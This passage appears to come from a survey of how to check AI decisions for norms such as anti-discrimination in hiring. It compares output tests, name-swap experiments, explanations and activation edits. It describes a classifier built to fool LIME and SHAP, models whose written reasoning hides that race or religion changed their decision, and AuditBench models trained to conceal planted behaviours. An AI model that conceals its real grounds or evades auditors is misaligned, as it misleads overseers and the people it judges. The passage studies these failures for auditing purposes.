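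People also make translation errors, as the gift-card formula shows. Reddy and colleagues wrote their baggage gate by hand, and 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The overall gain in success had hidden this fault, which supports their recommendation to audit each gate separately.

Some disagreements come from the policy itself. The two people who labelled Im's episodes read the same policy, but at first they agreed in only 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied. Agreement rose to 74% after they settled on a narrower criterion based on the final result. None of the automatic evaluators that Im applied to all the episodes did better than a rule that labelled every episode compliant. A model that translates such a policy into a formula has to choose one reading of each unclear clause, and the formula will not show that other readings were possible.

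The company's own staff could check a draft rule by judging short traces, without reading any logic. One likely mistake in the lookup rule is to omit the condition that the lookup and the cancellation concern the same booking. Such a draft would accept a trace in which the agent looks up booking A17 and then cancels B42, which anyone at the airline can see is wrong.

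## Checking the output compared with explaining the model

The airline's policy governs the agent's actions, which the trace records. Other norms govern the reasons for a decision. Anti-discrimination law, for example, forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their race. Suppose an employer uses a language model to read applications and choose whom to interview, and the model rejects a Black applicant with four years' experience. The monitor receives her application and the answer "reject", which would be the same whether the model rejected her for her race or for having too little experience. The monitor therefore cannot establish a breach from a single output.

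This norm is a hard test for the argument behind output checking, which runs as follows:

1. What matters is whether the system's outputs meet the norm.
2. People can state the norm in terms that a monitor can observe.
3. The labeller reports the relevant facts correctly.
4. Therefore, people can find out whether the system complies without explaining the model.

The premises are plausible for the hospital's drug ban, because the hospital wants the drug withheld whatever the basis for the program's output, and the laboratory values and drug codes are on file. All of the premises are doubtful for a rule such as "Do not decide on grounds of race".

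### Whether reasons matter when the decision is right

Suppose two employers each reject a Black applicant who lacks a required licence. The first rejects her because she lacks the licence, while the second rejects her because of her race and never checks for a licence. The outputs are identical, and the licence rule supports both, but only the second employer has broken the norm. The second employer will also reject the next Black applicant who has a licence, so the reasons matter for future outputs too. The benefit classifier that was 99% accurate while ignoring two of the six conditions had a similar fault.

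Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, reply that people already judge one another without access to motives. They draw on moral psychology, where many models hold that emotional intuition starts an action and the person finds reasons for it afterwards. Within a legal or moral system, others can ignore the original motive if the action and the reasons given for it comply with the shared standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to treat machines the same way. A separate program, which they call an ethico-legal governor, would take the black box's decision and search a formal theory of law and ethics for a justification. They also consider using a second neural network to produce the reasons. Its workings would be hidden too, but they see this as less of a problem if the reasons comply with the standards.

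Their paper is a research manifesto and reports no experiment. The proposal suits the drug ban, where any adequate justification will do, but not the norm about race. A governor that looks for a lawful reason to reject someone will usually find one, so it would approve the second employer's decision by citing the missing licence. To detect the breach, it would have to establish whether the licence made the difference, which means finding out how the employer would have treated a similar applicant of another race. The first premise therefore holds only if "outputs" includes the answers the system would have given in other cases.

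### Restating the norm so that a monitor can apply it

The simplest restatement is a rule about group rates: the employer might require each racial group's interview rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A monitor can check this from ordinary records. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants have the required licence.

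| Whom the model interviews | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Rate rule | Decisions that turned on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a licence | 60 | 40 | Violated | 0 |
| 50 from each group | 50 | 50 | Satisfied | 20 |

In the second row, the model rejects ten white applicants who have a licence and selects ten Black applicants without one for interviews. The rule passes this model and flags the one that ignored race. A large gap in rates is still a good reason to investigate. People may also object to unequal outcomes whatever caused them, but that objection rests on a different norm.

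A closer restatement assumes that a ground for a decision makes a difference to it. If race was not a ground, changing only the applicant's race would not change the decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this idea to study employers by sending out identical résumés under different names. The test is easy to repeat with a language model, because the tester can submit the same application twice under different names.

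Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give a statistical version. Let D⁺ be the number of applications that the model accepts only under a Black-sounding name, D⁻ the number it accepts only under a white-sounding name, and n the number of applications. The difference in acceptance rates is

Δ = (D⁺ − D⁻) / n

If the names make no systematic difference, the decision should flip about equally often in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from this:

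χ² = (D⁺ − D⁻)² / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, 60 flip in favour of the Black-sounding name and 25 in favour of the white-sounding one. Then Δ is 3.5 percentage points and χ² is 35²/85 = 14.4. Chance alone would produce a χ² at least this large less than once in 5,000 tests.

With 40 flips in each direction, both results would be zero. That is correct if the model's answers vary at random. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same application, the name decided 80 cases, and the test misses them because they cancel out. An employer could favour Black applicants for one job and white applicants for another and still pass. For a deterministic model, the norm therefore requires counting every flip, not just the difference between the two directions.

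Arcuschin and colleagues ran the test on seven models, using 1,336 hiring cases. Five models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, and five favoured women. The norm forbids deciding on race in either direction, so these are possible breaches. Arcuschin and colleagues call them systematic shifts and leave the user to judge whether a shift is wrong.

### A pass depends on the prompt

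A model may pass the name test under one set of instructions and fail it under another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first used short prompts with an instruction not to discriminate, as earlier studies had done, and found a racial gap in interview rates close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black applicants, although the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate.

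Given the same description, three commercial models developed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason in writing first, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so those phrases do not explain the direction of the gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that instructions failed similarly in Japanese, with five models favouring women even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

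An employer therefore has to test the exact prompt it uses, and test again whenever it changes that prompt. This weakens the second premise without refuting it. A version of the norm can be checked by observation, but a pass shows compliance only under the conditions tested.

### What counts as changing only race

A name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their race, so race may not be the cause of a flip. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because other sociocultural markers remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies these markers in anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line placing the applicant in a college's alumni network. The models favoured alumni of Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those of Georgetown and Emory. But colleges also differ in prestige, region and academic focus,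 so the test alone can't show that the models were responding to race.

Some people would make the deeper objection that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else in place, because race has affected where the person lived, studied and worked. On this view, the test examines how the model reacts to a signal of race, not how it treats people of that race. This is a fair limit on what a pass means, but it does not excuse a failure, because a model has no acceptable reason to change its decision when only the name changes.

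An explanation of the model promises to identify the ground itself, and to do so for the individual decision that an applicant complains about.

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-rate rule | Ordinary records, with each person's race | The groups fare differently | Whether race was a ground for any decision |
| Test that changes one attribute | The ability to run the system again | Changing the signal of race changes decisions | Whether the model reacted to race or to something else in the signal |
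| Explanation of the model | An explanation method, and sometimes access to the model's internals | What the model used, if the explanation is accurate | Whether the explanation is accurate |

Like the dedicated tests of the benefit classifier, the test in the middle row needs someone to make up cases and run them. A regulator who receives only the employer's records can apply the first method but not the second.

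### Who knows the applicant's race

The third premise fails because a group-rate rule needs each applicant's race, and many applications don't state it. A labeller could guess race from names, but its mistakes would hide part of the gap. Suppose the model interviews 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the groups are equal in size, and the labeller mislabels a quarter of each group. The interview rate is then 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55% for people labelled white and 45% for people labelled Black. The true ratio of Black to white interview rates is 67%, but the monitor computes 82%, so the employer passes the 80% rule.

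The employer could ask applicants for their race, at some loss of privacy. The name test avoids the need to ask because the tester chooses the name and knows what it signals. However, the tester must make sure that nothing else in the application has changed. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model wrote the altered applications. After a check by another model, the researchers dropped 42% of the attributes they had planned to test, and they acknowledge that some flawed versions probably got through.

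Explaining the model instead of checking its output does not avoid the problem of bad labels. SHAP can assign an importance to race only if race is one of the model's features. A written application has no race feature, only details such as names, colleges and clubs, so someone still has to decide which of these stand for race.

### Explanations that concealed the ground

The best-known evidence against relying on explanations predates the current generation of language models. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely on race, and designed them so that neither explanation method revealed this. One classifier, which used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, predicted that every African American defendant was at high risk of reoffending and that nobody else was.

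The trick exploits the altered copies of a case that both methods rely on, which often look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell real records from altered ones, then combined the parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the racist classifier and ψ is a harmless one that uses an invented feature unrelated to race. The classifier f produces the output for every real defendant, while ψ produces most of the outputs that LIME and SHAP use. Slack and colleagues report that the explanations did not list race as important for any test case.

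A group-rate rule would have exposed this classifier, because it labelled 100% of one group and 0% of the other as high-risk. Changing only the race in a real record would probably have exposed it too, since the altered record would still look real. The attack does require a dishonest developer, and people have worked on defences. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and reports that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the bias substantially better than either method alone.

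Explanations can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal: a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tested three kinds of explanation. The first highlights parts of the image, the second measures the influence of a named concept, and the third lists the most influential training examples. When the researchers knew what to look for, the first two kinds could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. None of the three conclusively revealed the signal when it was unknown. Highlighting also raised false alarms about models that did not use the signal.

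They then gave explanations of a dog-breed classifier to 200 people and asked whether they would recommend it for use. No explanation helped participants notice the fault if they had not been warned about irrelevant signals. Among those who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. If Adebayo and colleagues are right, an explanation can help someone confirm a suspicion that a model uses race, but that person could also run the name test. Explanations would be least reliable for faults nobody has thought of, which is where people need them most.

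### What language models write about their own decisions

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a kind of explanation that LIME and SHAP cannot. Karvonen and Marks examined this reasoning in the conditions where a model's decisions showed a significant gap. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o both found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length and selected Black and female candidates for interview 10% to 11% more often. On 63 résumés, its decision flipped with the demographic signal, with no acknowledgement of this in its reasoning.

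Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern in loan decisions. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, arguing that a good credit record outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A monitor that read the reasoning would usually have found a plausible financial argument.

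The reasoning still has some value. Many other factors that changed the models' decisions, such as international experience, did appear in it. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences, and counted one only if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of flipped decisions, so their results can't show how often reasoning is accurate overall. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more accurate on hard problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps. Résumé screening is not such a problem, since it is easy to write a plausible reason for either answer.

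How often responses mention an attribute also varies between models. One attribute related to race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a response can mention race and still mislead about its effect. In loan decisions, Grok's responses described demographic details as irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues think such remarks led their software to discard some real biases as "mentioned". All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

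### What the inside of a model can add

The strongest evidence for explanation also comes from Karvonen and Marks. While a model processes a text, it represents each part as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded the average activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". They then edited the activations while the model was reading résumés:

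v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here v is an activation, u is the race direction scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v extends in that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 3 and 1, b is 2, and the edit sets every activation to 2 in that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They did the same for gender.

On four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1% and always to less than 2.5%, in the same realistic conditions where instructions had failed. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. More important for a norm about reasons, it also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had computed the direction from separate texts that did not involve those colleges. If the models had favoured Howard's alumni because of the university's prestige, removing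 the information about race should have made little difference. The edit therefore gives evidence that the models treated the college as a sign of race, whereas the name and college tests could show only that a signal affected the output.

Examining the model's internals supplemented the output test but did not replace it, because Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by changing names and used the same outputs to confirm that the edit worked. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, which employers don't have when they use a commercial model through its maker's interface. Karvonen and Marks tried the edit only on open models.

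In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a test of whether studying a model's internals can reveal a fault that nobody has named. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model without knowing what was wrong with it and made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

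| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation and a tool that pushes the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Ordinary conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The last tool does not look inside the model. Five tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received a milder form of training against confession. They gave almost no benefit for models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes ignored or misunderstood useful evidence from a tool, so better investigators might get more out of the same tools.

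The researchers had planted these faults, and faults that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. Still, the results undermine the common argument that only inspecting a model's internals can reveal what no rule anticipated. Arcuschin and colleagues add further evidence against that argument. They had a language model read 30 applications for each task and propose attributes that might matter, then changed each attribute to test its effect. This revealed effects that earlier studies had not looked for, such as one model's preference for job applicants who spoke Spanish and others' preference for loan applications in formal English. When the researchers planted secret biases, the method found 85% of them. It cannot find a bias that the language model doesn't propose, but people who inspect a model's internals also have to recognise what they are looking at.

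### Readable models, or reasons for the person affected

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should use models they can read in the first place, instead of choosing between checking a black box and explaining it. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) cites her description of an explanation as, typically, a second model meant to imitate most of what the black box does. Unless the imitation is perfect, in which case people could use it instead of the black box, it is wrong in some cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

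A readable model is a great advantage when checking the norm about race. If the employer selects applicants by a short list of rules about licences and experience, anyone can see that race is not among the criteria. A rule about postal addresses would be just as easy to read, but it would take data on who lives where to show whether the address stands in for race. A short list of rules also can't be applied directly to a covering letter, so the employer would need people, or another model, to turn each application into facts. Any prejudice in that step would affect the selection without appearing in the rules.

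Wasserman Rozen and colleagues criticise explanations for the people affected on different grounds. They find that giving reasons serves four purposes in law. It improves decisions, helps people challenge them, respects people's autonomy, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons improves decisions because a manager who has to write down why she rejected someone thinks more carefully and worries about her reputation, but a model does neither. They also doubt that current explanations are clear or reliable enough to support a challenge, or that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

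Finally, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanations give decisions too much authority. A fluent reason makes people accept a decision whether or not the reason is true, and Claude Sonnet 4's loan reasoning is a good example of one that sounds right. However, the argument about pressure gives too little weight to the people who choose and configure the model. An employer that must explain thousands of rejections has a reason to test its system first. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this possibility but expect the effect to be small, without evidence either way. They also admit that they offer no alternative.

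### Contesting a decision and questioning a system

In *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue that explaining how a decision was made doesn't show whether it followed the rules, which is what a person contesting it needs to know. They propose that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a formal specification that the organisation's lawyers and developers write together and, ideally, a regulator approves. When someone contests a decision, the organisation would check it against the contract.

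One example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline but did not accept that the software's autonomy made any difference. A contract for such software might require that cheaper fare classes sell out before more expensive ones open, and that each class stay within 30% of its average price on the same route and day over the previous five years. To check a fare later, the airline must keep the inputs, the relevant events and the version of the software that set the price.

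Checking only contested decisions saves computing time, but it relies on people to notice that something is wrong. A passenger can see that a fare has jumped, but a rejected applicant can't see how the model treated others. The contract could still help her if it included the name test. The employer would rerun the stored version of the model on her application under several names and report whether the answer changed. Aler Tubella and colleagues do not discuss norms about reasons, and they expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world.

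In *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves propose questioning a system about a whole policy instead of a single decision. One program, the "investigator", picks a topic from the policy. Another, the "suspect", runs the learned system on relevant inputs and describes the outputs in the policy's terms. Their example is a film recommender. If a user enters an independent action film directed by a woman, the ten recommendations must cover at least ten genres, so that a lack of data on such films doesn't narrow the suggestions.

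Two answers conflict if their inputs are similar but their descriptions differ, for example if one film leads to a high variety of genres and a similar film leads to a medium variety. In a small trial with ten answers about films directed by women, only three did not conflict with any other. The investigator can apply a strict standard, accepting a policy only if its description holds in every defensible way of resolving the conflicts, or a loose one, accepting it if the description holds in at least one. Neither standard tests whether the system complies in a set share of cases, such as 90%.

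In hiring, whether the investigator finds discrimination depends on how similarity is defined. If applicants with the same licence and experience count as similar, then interviewing a white applicant and rejecting an equally qualified Black applicant is an inconsistency, and the investigator finds it. If similar applicants must also be of the same race, the investigator never compares these two, and a model that rejected every Black applicant would look consistent. People therefore have to write the definition, because it sets the norm for which differences between applicants can justify treating them differently.

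### What European law requires

The law draws on both approaches. Aler Tubella and colleagues write in *Contestable Black Boxes* that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation guarantees people the right to contest a decision that significantly affects them and relies solely on automated processing. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications.

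Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly, which may require an explanation, and to disregard or override it, which does not. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system in use, following the developer's instructions, and to keep its logs for at least six months. A norm base would be one way to monitor the system, but the Act doesn't prescribe formal rules. Article 86 gives people harmed by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Such an explanation is closer to an account of the reasons for the decision than to a description of the model's computation.

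An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Oversight and monitoring duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Under Article 86, the employer might tell the rejected applicant that a model ranked the applications and that her four years' experience counted against her. That could accurately summarise what the model wrote, but she would still not know whether the model would have selected her for an interview under another name. The employer can find that out only by running her application again with the name changed.
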